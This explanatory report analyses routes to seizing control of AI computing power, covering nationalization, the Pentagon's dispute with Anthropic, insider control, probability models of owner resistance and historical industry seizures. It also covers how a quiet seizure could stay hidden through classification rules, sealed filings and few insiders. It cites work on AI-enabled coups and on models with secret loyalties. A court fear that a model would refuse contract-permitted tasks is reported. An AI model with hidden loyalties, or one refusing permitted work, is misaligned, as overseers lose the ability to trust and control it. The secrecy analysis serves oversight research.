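Nationalization usually means that a state takes ownership of a company, often by passing a law and paying the shareholders. In May 2026, *The Atlantic* published an article by Matteo Wong and Lila Shroff on nationalizing AI. Congress could probably nationalize an AI company if it paid fair compensation. A president acting alone could spend only money that Congress had already approved.

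Buying control of the largest owners of AI computing would be extremely expensive, since Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon were each worth more than $2 trillion in late 2025. At some companies, the controlling shareholders would also have to agree to sell. A government that bought every share in Meta except Mark Zuckerberg's would have only about 39 percent of the votes.

The US government has taken a smaller stake in Intel, which runs chip factories. In August 2025 Intel agreed to issue the government 433 million shares, or about 10 percent of the company, for $8.9 billion. The money came from grants that the government had already awarded but not yet paid, so Congress didn't vote on the purchase. The government became one of Intel's largest shareholders, but it didn't gain formal control, because it got no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

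A tenth of Alphabet would cost more than $200 billion, over twenty times as much as the Intel stake, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin could still outvote the government if they voted together. But a stake doesn't have to be large to carry special rights. In June 2025 the government approved Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel on condition of receiving a single "golden share", which lets the president block decisions such as moving the headquarters or closing certain plants. The government paid nothing for the share because the companies needed its approval for the deal.

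A golden share in a cloud company could let a government veto data center sales or large rental contracts. The government could use the veto to stop the company from giving compute to others, but not to make it start a training run. To get the share, the government would need the company's consent or some legal power over it, such as the power to review a foreign investment.

### Pressure through contracts and licenses

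A government can also threaten to withhold business or permission until a company does what it wants. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is the best-documented attempt to do this to a frontier AI developer. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts.

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all restrictions on military use and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. CEO Dario Amodei said Claude wasn't safe for either purpose and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

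On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies. He warned that he might instead invoke the DPA, designate Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

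The government then blacklisted the company instead of invoking the DPA. About an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then barred military contractors, suppliers and partners from doing any business with Anthropic. Agencies began removing Claude the same day. But on March 4, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company a security risk, one of his under secretaries emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

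Hegseth's order to contractors threatened Anthropic far more than the loss of its own Pentagon agreement. The agreement's full $200 million would cover less than five days of the rent Anthropic later agreed to pay SpaceX. But Amazon and Google, which owned most of the chips Anthropic used, are both Pentagon cloud contractors. If they had followed the order literally, Anthropic would have lost nearly all its compute without the government taking over any data centers. A laboratory that rents its chips is therefore much easier to shut down through its suppliers than one that owns its chips.

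The formal designation in March was narrower and covered work on national security systems. Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on March 26 but delayed her order for a week to allow an appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). The government appealed on April 2.

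On August 27 Lin made her ruling permanent. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the law behind the designation didn't let Hegseth order contractors to boycott the company. The law covers the risk that an adversary might sabotage a system, and the Pentagon's whole case for that risk was a four-page memo. In it, the Pentagon warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the company has no access to its models once they are running on Pentagon systems. The government later argued instead that Anthropic might sabotage a future version.

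Anthropic's loss on one of its claims shows a limit of *Youngstown*. The company argued that Trump had no authority to order every agency to stop using its products. Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California decided that it hadn't shown that he clearly exceeded his powers. Presidents have more freedom to tell agencies what not to buy, as Trump did, than to take private property, as Truman did. The court also left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

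The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached a different result under the other procurement law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. On April 8 it refused to suspend the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges didn't want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active military conflict. On September 25 they ruled for the Pentagon, two to one.

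The majority accepted that Anthropic probably meant well but considered its intentions irrelevant. In its view, the Pentagon had reason to fear that the company would design Claude to refuse tasks that the contract allowed. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and stop contractors from using it in defense work, but that the ruling doesn't bar other agencies from using it. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

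The disagreement is partly about who should decide how the military uses a product it depends on. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticize the government or decline its business. But Thayer also argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by keeping control over lawful military uses. On the other side, 17 former national security officials told the D.C. Circuit that its decision would let governments punish "any company that falls out of favor", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

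Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18. As of late November, the court had not announced a decision, and one designation was void while the other remained in force. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

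Anthropic lost government business because of the pressure, but the Pentagon didn't get the contract it wanted. The dispute also showed that a contract does little to restrain a government that already has a copy of a model. The usage limits on the Pentagon's version of Claude existed only in the contract, and Anthropic couldn't see how the military used the model or shut it off. A government willing to break the contract could have kept running that copy, but it would have needed Anthropic's cooperation to get the next version.

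Licenses give a government similar leverage over chipmakers. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China in return for export licenses. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the arrangement was legally doubtful, but a company that needs the license has little reason to sue. Data center owners also need permits for construction, power and emissions, many from state and local governments.

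Companies sometimes accept new obligations without a formal threat. On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee their work, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, can't be enforced in court and gives the government no control over chips. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which together owned about a third of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, didn't sign it.

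### Control from inside

A chief executive has to persuade fewer people than anyone outside the company would. Moving chips between teams normally needs no outside approval. The executive also starts with working data centers, the credentials to run them and engineers used to following instructions.

The board can dismiss an executive who misuses this authority, unless the executive controls who is elected to the board, as Zuckerberg does. Other shareholders can sue, but courts usually don't second-guess a business decision that directors made carefully, in good faith and without a conflict of interest. The shareholders would have to show that the decision benefited the executive or controlling shareholder and harmed the company, and such cases can take years.

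Employees can act much faster. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman was back by November 22. The board had the legal power to remove him, but it couldn't run the company without its staff and Microsoft, its main supplier of compute. An executive who tried to use a company's chips for a political takeover could face the same problem. But a board might find it very hard to stop an executive whose employees were that loyal.

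An insider normally controls only one company, which could be enough to use frontier AI computing but not to deny it to others. Several controlling shareholders acting together could control more companies, but not Microsoft or Amazon.

The legal obstacles are weakest when a government and an insider cooperate. If the heads of the companies that own the most compute gave a president what he asked for, the government would not have seized anything, so *Youngstown* and the Fifth Amendment would be of little use. The companies' shareholders and customers could still sue over broken duties or contracts, but they would first have to find out what had happened.

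China is closer to that situation all the time. The Communist Party appoints the heads of major state-owned companies and has branches inside many private ones. A 2017 law requires companies to assist state intelligence work. In 2020, regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticized them in a speech. In 2021, a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got the right to name one of the subsidiary's three directors. A Chinese leader who wanted to seize the country's AI computing power, equivalent to roughly 1 million Nvidia H100 chips, would still depend on the companies' engineers, but the owners would have little chance of stopping him in court.

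In the United States, the parties and obstacles are different for each route:

| Route | Parties to be reached | Main legal obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Physical occupation | Every site, plus engineers who can run it | Criminal law, the Fourth Amendment and limits on using troops at home |
| Emergency order | The heads of the companies, who may be told to keep operating | *Youngstown*, the narrow terms of emergency statutes and the duty to pay compensation |
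| Compulsory contract | One or more cloud companies or AI developers | The order must serve national defense, and the DPA doesn't transfer ownership or management |
| Purchase or equity stake | Shareholders with enough votes, and usually Congress for the money | Congress's control of spending, and the rights of other shareholders |
| Pressure through contracts and licenses | The company itself, or the suppliers it depends on | Free speech, due process and the limits of procurement and licensing laws |
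| Control from inside | The chief executive or controlling shareholder, and key staff | Directors' duties, shareholder lawsuits and contracts with tenants |

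## Do fewer targets make a seizure easier?

Every route to control depends on people who could refuse to cooperate, so a seizer who has to win over fewer people faces fewer possible refusals. But a few large companies may resist better than many small ones. The number of owners needed would also vary by seizer, from only one to nearly all of them.

### The case that concentration is dangerous

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a country. It assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. Until now, anyone staging a coup has needed soldiers and officials to take part or stand aside, but AI that could do their work would remove that need.

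If everyone had equally good AI, different groups could still keep each other in check. The danger is greatest when a few people have much stronger AI than anyone else can use, which Davidson and colleagues call exclusive access. They think this could happen because only a few organizations develop frontier AI and a few people lead each one. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever held the top score on GPQA Diamond, a test of very difficult science questions.

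The number of developers will probably fall further, because training costs are rising and a company whose AI could do AI research might pull far ahead of its competitors. A government might also merge the developers for security reasons. Inside each company, managers will probably restrict the most dangerous models to fewer employees, but a chief executive could demand an exemption. Executives can also direct more compute to their own projects.

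Compute matters here because it determines how many copies of an AI system its owner can run. Davidson and colleagues use a projection that the largest AI company will have 100 million H100e in 2030, and assume that the chips run at 40 percent of peak speed. Estimates of how much computing a human brain does range from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. If AI got as much done with each operation as a brain does, the number of human-level copies would be:

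(10^8 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.4) ÷ (10^13 to 10^17) ≈ 1 million to 10 billion

By the same arithmetic, Colossus 2 could run between 12,000 and 120 million copies today. The calculation depends on AI that may not exist for years, but even 12,000 copies would be a large expert workforce for one person to command.

Capturing one company would not by itself give the seizer exclusive access to frontier AI, since the other companies would still have their own models and chips. The seizer would need either a large technical lead or to stop rivals from using their computing, which would mean seizing it from far more owners.

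### One Western project or several

Frontier AI development would be most concentrated if a single project did all of it for the United States and its allies. Some people want a government to set up such a project, often modeled on the Manhattan Project, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares having one project with having several.

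Companies racing to be first may neglect safety, and a merger would remove much of the pressure to race. But competitors also have reasons to examine each other's systems and publish safety research, and regulation could slow a race without a merger. The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling Western chips might extend the American lead and give the United States time to slow down later, or it might prompt China to pool its own chips and speed up.

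The effect on security is also unclear. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them, but it would be a more tempting target for spies. A government could require several companies to meet the same high standards.

Forethought is very uncertain but tentatively opposes a merger into a single project because it would concentrate power. With no competitors, few outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and the project would have less reason to sell its best models. It would also be closer to the president than several companies could be. Lawmakers could limit the project to the first stage of training and to safety testing, and require it to share its models with companies that would adapt and sell them. But a project with that much power might ignore the rules.

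Davidson and colleagues add that outsiders might be unable to check a single project's AI for secret loyalties, meaning hidden training to serve one person. The army and the government would both depend on that project, so a secret loyalty could affect all their systems at once. If a government centralizes development anyway, they recommend a partnership with private companies over nationalization. They also want legislative committees, courts and ideally allied governments to oversee the project.

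After a merger, a seizer would have to control only one organization, but the chips would still be in the same data centers. The merger would mainly help someone already inside, because a president or director who lawfully ran the project would have its compute without seizing anything.

Rising costs don't make a merger inevitable. Forethought points out that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, the market could support at least two projects. Antitrust law also discourages monopolies, and a government can influence companies through contracts without merging them.

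Interest in nationalization grew in 2026, which the Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* attributes to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In March, Sam Altman said that building AGI might be better as a government project, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose turning the two companies into public agencies. Their plan would separate product development from compute operations and have Congress oversee product development, as it does the national laboratories. Google, Meta and SpaceX would stay private, so the plan would concentrate control much less than a single national project would.

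### A model of resistance

Suppose that a seizer needs every one of *n* owners to cooperate, and that each owner resists with probability *p*, whatever the others do. The probability that nobody resists is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

The table uses *p* = 0.2. This and the model's other probabilities are invented, because there are no data to estimate them from.

| Owners | Probability that nobody resists |
|---|---|
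| 1 | 80% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 50 | 0.001% |

If each owner has a 20 percent chance of resisting, going from 5 owners to 50 makes success about 23,000 times less likely. But the result is very sensitive to that chance, *p*. Fifty owners with a 2.2 percent chance each would be no harder to win over than five with a 20 percent chance each. One large company that replaced ten small ones would need an 89 percent chance of resisting to be as big an obstacle as the ten together.

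Someone who wants to use the chips needs only one cooperative owner, as long as that owner has enough compute. If each owner independently has an 80 percent chance of giving in, the chance that at least one does rises from 80 percent with one owner to 99.97 percent with five. More owners therefore make it easier to seize chips for use, until capacity is split among so many owners that none has enough for a frontier model.

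Seizing compute to deny it to others is closer to the original calculation, because the seizer would need about 99 percent of the world's AI compute to stop everyone else from training another Grok 4. A seizer with a more modest goal could succeed even if some owners refused. The next table assumes that all owners are the same size.

| Share of owners needed | 5 owners | 10 owners | 50 owners |
|---|---|---|---|
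| All | 33% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 80 percent | 74% | 68% | 58% |
| 70 percent | 74% | 88% | 97% |

In the last row, having more owners helps the seizer. On average, 80 percent of owners give in, and with many owners the actual share is usually close to that average, so a seizer who needs only 70 percent can be fairly sure of success. Having many owners strongly protects against seizure only if the seizer needs a larger share than the average that would give in.

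### When owners influence one another

Owners probably wouldn't decide independently. They would face the same government, read the same news and watch what the others did. To allow for this, suppose that with probability *c* all the owners copy one of them, and that otherwise each decides alone. The probability that nobody resists becomes:

*c*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)^*n*

| Chance that owners copy one another | 5 owners | 50 owners |
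|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 37% | 8% |
| 50% | 56% | 40% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% |

Each owner still has a 20 percent chance of resisting, but even a 10 percent chance that the owners copy one another makes it thousands of times more likely that all 50 give in. If they always copy one another, the number of owners makes no difference. Copying can also help the owners. With five owners and a 50 percent chance of copying, the probability that all of them resist rises from 0.03 percent to 10 percent.

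A seizer might do better still by approaching the owners one at a time. Suppose the first owner has a 20 percent chance of resisting, and each surrender halves the next owner's chance. The probability that every owner gives in is then 66 percent with five owners and 65 percent with 50. Coups can work in a similar way. Davidson and colleagues note that some have succeeded with only a few battalions because the plotters kept other forces from intervening, often by making success look inevitable.

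The owners could protect themselves by agreeing that if one resists, all will. With five owners, the probability that nobody resists would still be 33 percent. But a seizer who needed only four of the five would now fail if even one resisted, so the probability of success would fall from 74 percent to 33 percent.

### Why a few rich owners might resist better

Five companies could make such an agreement more easily than 50. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups organize more easily than large ones because each member gets a bigger share of the benefit. Five chief executives can also all talk in an afternoon and quickly notice if one stops cooperating.

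Large companies can also afford long lawsuits, while a small neocloud that has lost its chips and still owes money to lenders might go bankrupt before it wins. Having many owners does provide more potential plaintiffs, though, and one successful plaintiff can be enough to defeat a seizure order. Large companies have more political influence too. Meta alone spent more than $24 million lobbying the US federal government in 2024.

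The government also depends on these companies. In 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for cloud computing contracts worth up to $9 billion in total. If the government shut down their data centers, it could lose some of its own records and military software. The shutdown would also hurt businesses that use the same clouds and the millions of people whose pension funds own the companies' shares. Many of them would probably object.

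But a large company also has more to lose if the government threatens its contracts and licenses. If one or two shareholders control the company, the government may need to persuade or frighten only them.

Companies have responded differently to smaller demands. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and sued, while Intel, Nvidia and AMD made deals with the government. None of these companies faced the loss of its whole business, so their responses are only weak evidence of how they would react to a seizure. Still, these responses give some reason to doubt that a large company would resist 89 percent of the time, which is how often it would have to resist in the model to replace ten small ones.

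### The same concentration helps regulators

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* presents concentration as an opportunity for lawful oversight. A relatively small number of data centers hold much of the compute for frontier AI, so a government could regulate them without monitoring ordinary computers. The paper estimates that data center AI chips made up less than 1 percent of high-end chips in 2022.

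The paper says governments could use this concentration to see who can develop advanced AI, to steer compute toward beneficial projects and to enforce safety rules. Possible measures include an international register of AI chips, reports from cloud companies on large training runs and technology for stopping chips remotely.

Some of these measures would be much more useful than others to someone seizing compute. A register would show who had the chips but wouldn't give anyone control of them. A remote switch would let whoever controlled it deny compute to many companies without any board's agreement, so the number of owners would hardly matter. The paper acknowledges that such switches create security risks and warns that powerful people and companies could use greater government control over compute for their own ends.

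One safeguard is to require several parties to approve any use of the switch. If using the switch required the consent of five officials, and each independently refused an improper order with probability 0.2, a seizer would get all five approvals only 33 percent of the time. The officials would provide the same protection as five owners, but only if they were independent, and a president who could dismiss all five might need to persuade very few of them.

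The paper also recommends limiting the rules to industrial-scale computing, reviewing them at least once a year and protecting whistleblowers by law. Davidson and colleagues, who worry mainly about a seizure of power, also want developers to tell trusted outsiders who uses their AI and how much compute it takes. Both groups therefore see some central knowledge of compute as a protection, even though it could help someone planning a seizure choose targets.

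### Railways, coal mines and oil wells

Governments have taken over whole industries before, including some with far more owners than AI computing has.

| Seizure | Owners and facilities | Speed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US railways, 1917 | About 2,900 companies, 185 of them with major systems | Two days after the order | Owners received compensation and got the railways back after 26 months |
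| US coal mines, 1943 and 1946 | Thousands of mines with many different owners | Within about a day | Miners went on strike again, and owners eventually got the mines back |
| Mexican oil, 1938 | 17 foreign companies, one of which produced more than half the oil | The day of the decree | Mexico kept the industry and later paid compensation |

After the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, American railway companies tried to coordinate themselves through a Railroads' War Board of five executives. The government later took over the railways, which EBSCO's *The Use of US Railroads During Wartime* attributes to the difficulty of managing so many private railways. The president already had the legal power to do this under a law Congress passed in 1916, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation's railroads*.

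On December 26, 1917, President Woodrow Wilson signed a proclamation that put the railways under government control from noon on December 28. Treasury Secretary William McAdoo took charge, but the companies' boards, officers and employees were to carry on as usual. Wilson offered the owners yearly payments based on their average operating income over the previous three years. Many owners had reason to welcome the offer, since the railways had financial difficulties and labor disputes, according to EBSCO's *The Railway Control Act*.

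Government control made separate railroad companies share facilities. Financial History (2024) reports that the new administration opened the Pennsylvania Railroad's New York terminal to other companies' trains and replaced 564 separate ticket offices with 101 shared ones. *U.S. Government Seizes Railroads* puts the administration's workforce at more than two million people. The National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records* dates the railroads' return to private control to March 1, 1920.

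None of the 185 major railways kept the government from taking its trains. If each had independently had a 20 percent chance of resisting, the chance that none would resist was about 1 in 10^18, so the simple model fits this case very badly. The railways faced the same war and law and received the same offer of payment, so they were likely to make the same choice. Each one's chance of resisting was probably also far below 20 percent.

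When the government seized coal mines in the 1940s, one union with a single leader caused it more trouble than the owners of thousands of mines did. President Roosevelt took over the mines on May 1, 1943, but the United Mine Workers, which had roughly half a million members, went on strike again that June. President Truman seized the soft-coal mines in May 1946, and the union stopped work again in November. Its members returned to work only after a federal court fined the union $3.5 million, a sum the Supreme Court later reduced.

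The Mexican oil companies were few, rich and well connected, and they fought hard. President Lázaro Cárdenas expropriated them on March 18, 1938, after they defied a court ruling requiring them to raise wages. The companies organized a boycott of Mexican oil and asked the American and British governments for help. Exports fell sharply, but Mexico found buyers in Germany and Italy, and Mexican workers kept the wells running.

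The companies didn't stay united. Sinclair, one of the American companies, settled separately in 1940. The other American companies were awarded about $24 million in 1942, far less than they had claimed, and the main British company settled in 1947.

In these cases, owners resisted least in the industries that had the most owners, while the oil companies in Mexico, which were the fewest, resisted longest and still lost. The cases show that having many owners doesn't always prevent a seizure, but they differ in too many other ways to show whether concentration makes one easier. For example, the railway owners kept their property and received a guaranteed income, while the oil companies lost theirs for good. Legal authority also matters, as the steel companies' victory over Truman in 1952 showed.

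The governments in all three cases also wanted the industry to keep working, so the cases provide no evidence about seizure for denial. Nor do they show how often powerful owners deter a government from trying, because if a president decided that an industry's companies were too strong to seize, there might be no seizure to study.

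## Would a seizure be noticed?

Presidents Wilson and Cárdenas announced the seizures they ordered, but someone who took control of AI computing through a company's management might not. Outsiders would probably notice soldiers at a data center, or a shutdown, within hours. It could take them weeks or longer to notice that a company had started using its chips for different work. Governments have kept arrangements with communications companies secret for decades.

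### What is visible from outside

An outsider could notice that a data center exists, that someone new controls it, or that its chips are doing different work. Satellite images and permits mostly help show that a data center exists, because a large site can hardly run without cooling equipment, generators and a substation. Control depends on votes, contracts and access credentials, which aren't visible from outside the building. Software can switch the chips from serving customers to training a model without anyone moving a machine.

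The change of user at Colossus 1 became public because Anthropic announced it. Epoch AI lists a satellite image from June 15, 2026, about two weeks after Anthropic probably started using the site. The image shows no major changes since February except new solar panels next to the building.

Small, obscure sites are harder to find but have too few chips for frontier training. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can reliably detect sites down to about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. A site of that size would need about four years to repeat Grok 4's training run. A quiet seizure would therefore more likely involve a well-known site whose purpose had changed.

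### How quickly the signals would appear

| Signal | Likely timing | Could the US government delay or hide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customers lose service | Minutes | No, though the company could give a false explanation |
| Staff resign or speak out | Hours to weeks | Partly, if what they know is classified |
| Owners or tenants sue | Days | Partly, through sealed filings and the state secrets privilege |
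| A listed company reports a change in control | Four business days | Partly, by classifying the details |
| Power use changes | Minutes, for someone with a fast meter on site | Site readings are normally private anyway |
| Foreign customers or governments protest | Hours to days | No |

A sudden seizure meant to deny others the use of the chips would be hard to miss, because customers would lose service when the chips shut down. A slower one could look like ordinary business. If a cloud company stopped renewing a laboratory's contracts, outsiders might blame a chip shortage.

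A seizure for use could avoid interrupting customers by taking only the chips used for training and research. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. If inference took 44 percent of that, as an earlier estimate suggests, about 970,000 H100e went to training and research. That would be enough to repeat Grok 4's training run in about 15 days. OpenAI's researchers would notice almost immediately, though, because their experiments would stop.

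The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires American listed companies to report a change in control, the departure of a director or top executive, or a major contract outside their ordinary business within four business days. That can mean six calendar days, in which Colossus 2 could do about 60 percent of Grok 4's training run.

People who buy large stakes also have to identify themselves. The U.S. *Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977* gave anyone who acquired more than 5 percent of a listed company's shares ten days to disclose the stake and, if they meant to take control, any plans for the company. The SEC has since shortened the deadline to five business days. But none of these rules requires a report if the executives and shareholders stay the same and only the work on the chips changes.

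A lawsuit could be filed just as quickly, but only if someone with a legal interest objected. The steel companies sued Truman immediately because he had taken their mills against their will. If a company's managers cooperated, the likely plaintiffs would be tenants who had lost their chips or shareholders who had found out about the seizure.

Employees would usually know before investors or courts did. Some might resign, and an unusual number of departures from one team could alert reporters. But former employees don't always feel free to explain why they left. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize the company and could cancel the vested shares of those who refused. It dropped the policy after reporters revealed it.

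A site's total power use is a weak signal because both training and inference can keep chips busy. American grid operators publish demand by region, not by customer, so outsiders rarely see one site's consumption. The utility sees it, but ordinary meters take a reading only every 15 minutes or so, which is not often enough to tell one kind of AI work from another.

Foreign customers would notice lost service as quickly as American customers and could sue in their own countries, as Nayara Energy did in India. Their governments could protest without fear of American secrecy laws. But a foreign government that learned of a quiet seizure through spying might stay silent to protect its source.

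### What the government could keep secret

A company may not put classified information in its reports to investors. *Disclosure detrimental to the national defense or foreign policy*, a 1968 rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the company to file a government agency's statement instead, saying that the information is classified or that a decision is pending. A parallel rule covers prospectuses. Investors would learn that something was missing, but not what. Such a statement from a large cloud company might not alarm them much, since several of these companies already do classified work.

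The government has a stronger way to hide transactions inside a company. Listed companies must keep accurate books and prevent anyone from using their assets without management's authorization. But the 1977 act exempts people who cooperate with a federal agency on national security under a specific written directive from the agency's head. The directive expires after a year unless the agency renews it, and the agency must send the congressional intelligence committees a summary every October.

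If an agency issued a directive in November, the committees might not receive a summary for 11 months. In that time, Colossus 2 could repeat Grok 4's training run more than 30 times. The exemption covers only bookkeeping and internal controls, so a company would still have to report a change in control to investors, subject to the rule on classified information.

A listed company must report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, but the attorney general can delay the report if it would endanger national security or public safety. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, national security delays can total 120 days, after which the SEC can grant more time. Even when the company reports the attack, it doesn't have to disclose whether the attack is still going on.

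An agency working with the company can help it request the delay, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Issues Guidelines in Response to National Security and Public Safety*. The company must still file if the attorney general hasn't decided in time, according to the law firm Skadden (2023). Officials had used the power "several times" by June 2024, according to *Cybersecurity* (2024). The delay could hide a break-in to a company's systems for months, but it wouldn't hide a takeover through a board or a legal order. Requiring the attorney general's approval offers little protection against a president who ordered the seizure, because the president can dismiss the attorney general.

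A foreign investor's dealings with the US government are mostly confidential too. *Confidentiality*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, bars the committee that reviews foreign investments from publishing what companies submit to it, though the committee can share it with Congress, courts, other agencies and allied governments.

The government can also ask a judge to seal court filings or exclude evidence that would endanger national security, under a privilege the Supreme Court recognized in 1953. President Barack Obama's 2009 order on classified information forbids officials from classifying information to conceal violations of the law. But those officials decide what to classify, and outsiders can't easily challenge the classification of a secret they don't know exists.

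### An open seizure and a quiet one

An open seizure of half the tracked compute would involve about 15 sites in nine states and Malaysia. Staff, neighbors, local officials and reporters would see it happen. A quiet seizure through three boards could capture half of the world's compute. It would involve perhaps 40 directors, plus the managers and engineers who carried out their instructions.

Concentrating computing in a few companies and data centers makes each one easier to watch. Investors, journalists, regulators and competitors follow the largest companies more closely than they follow dozens of small neoclouds, and big data centers attract local opponents. For example, Epoch AI's sources on Colossus 1 include an environmental group's appeal against the site's gas turbine permit.

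But concentration also means that fewer people have to keep a secret. Suppose that each person who knows about a seizure has a chance *q* of revealing it in any year, whatever the others do. If *n* people know, the probability that the secret lasts *t* years is:

(1 − *q*)^(*n* × *t*)

The table uses *q* = 1 percent, an invented figure, and compares a full year with the 15 days in the OpenAI example.

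| People who know | Secret for 15 days | Secret for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99% | 82% |
| 200 | 92% | 13% |
| 2,000 | 44% | almost 0 |

On these assumptions, even 200 people would probably keep the secret long enough to finish a training run, but not for a year. The number of people who know could be much smaller than the number who help, because an engineer might move chips to a new project without knowing its purpose.

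The result depends heavily on *q*. In 2016 the physicist David Robert Grimes used three exposed secrets, including the surveillance programs disclosed in 2013, to estimate *q* at about four in a million per person per year. At that rate, 2,000 people would have a 99 percent chance of keeping a secret for a year. But Grimes counted tens of thousands of government employees as possible leakers, and many of them probably knew nothing, so his rate is likely too low for people who know the secret.

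### Secret cooperation in the past

Governments have repeatedly obtained secret help from a few communications companies.

| Arrangement | Companies | Began | Became public | Time hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Shamrock | Three American telegraph companies | 1945 | 1975, through investigations in Congress | 30 years |
| Crypto AG | One Swiss maker of encryption machines | 1970 | 2020, through journalists | 50 years |
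| Wiretapping without warrants | Large American telephone companies | 2001 | 2005, through a newspaper | 4 years |
| PRISM | Nine internet services owned by seven companies | 2007 | 2013, through a contractor | 6 years |

In Project Shamrock, Western Union, RCA and ITT gave American intelligence agencies copies of international telegrams. The companies' executives worried about breaking the law and asked for assurances that the government wouldn't prosecute them. Few people at each company knew about the arrangement.

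Crypto AG is the closest precedent for a hidden change in control. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the company in 1970 and had it sell weakened encryption machines to foreign governments. Most employees and customers didn't know who owned it. The *Baltimore Sun* reported in 1995 that the machines were rigged, but the ownership didn't become public until 2020. Crypto AG wasn't listed on a stock exchange, so its change of ownership was much easier to hide than a takeover of Google or Microsoft would be.

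PRISM was a US National Security Agency (NSA) program that collected users' messages and other data from internet companies under secret legal orders. Microsoft was the first to take part, in 2007, and Apple the last, in 2012. In June 2013, newspapers published documents about it leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. He also leaked a secret court order that required Verizon to hand over records of its customers' phone calls.

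Some companies resisted, but the public didn't find out at the time. Yahoo challenged its order in a secret court and lost in 2008. Newspapers didn't identify Yahoo as the challenger until 2013, and the government released most of the records only in 2014. Qwest refused in 2001 to give the NSA its customers' phone records, but this wasn't widely known until 2006. So even if one owner resisted a seizure of compute, that might not warn anyone else.

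Insiders, journalists and congressional investigators exposed these arrangements. None came to light because of a company's filings or a service outage. The four cases can't show how long such arrangements usually stay secret, because any that are still secret are missing from the list.

Surveillance, however, is easier to hide than a large diversion of chips. A copied message still reaches its destination, but an H100 that is training a seizer's model can't do its owner's work at the same time. But cloud companies already have a way to do secret work. Since 2014, Amazon has run a separate cloud for the CIA and other intelligence agencies, using employees with security clearances who can't discuss what they see.

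### Laws that protect people who speak out

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 1, 2026, protects some employees of companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. A company may not punish staff who handle the most serious safety risks if they report a substantial danger to public safety, or a violation of the act, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, the company must also offer an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

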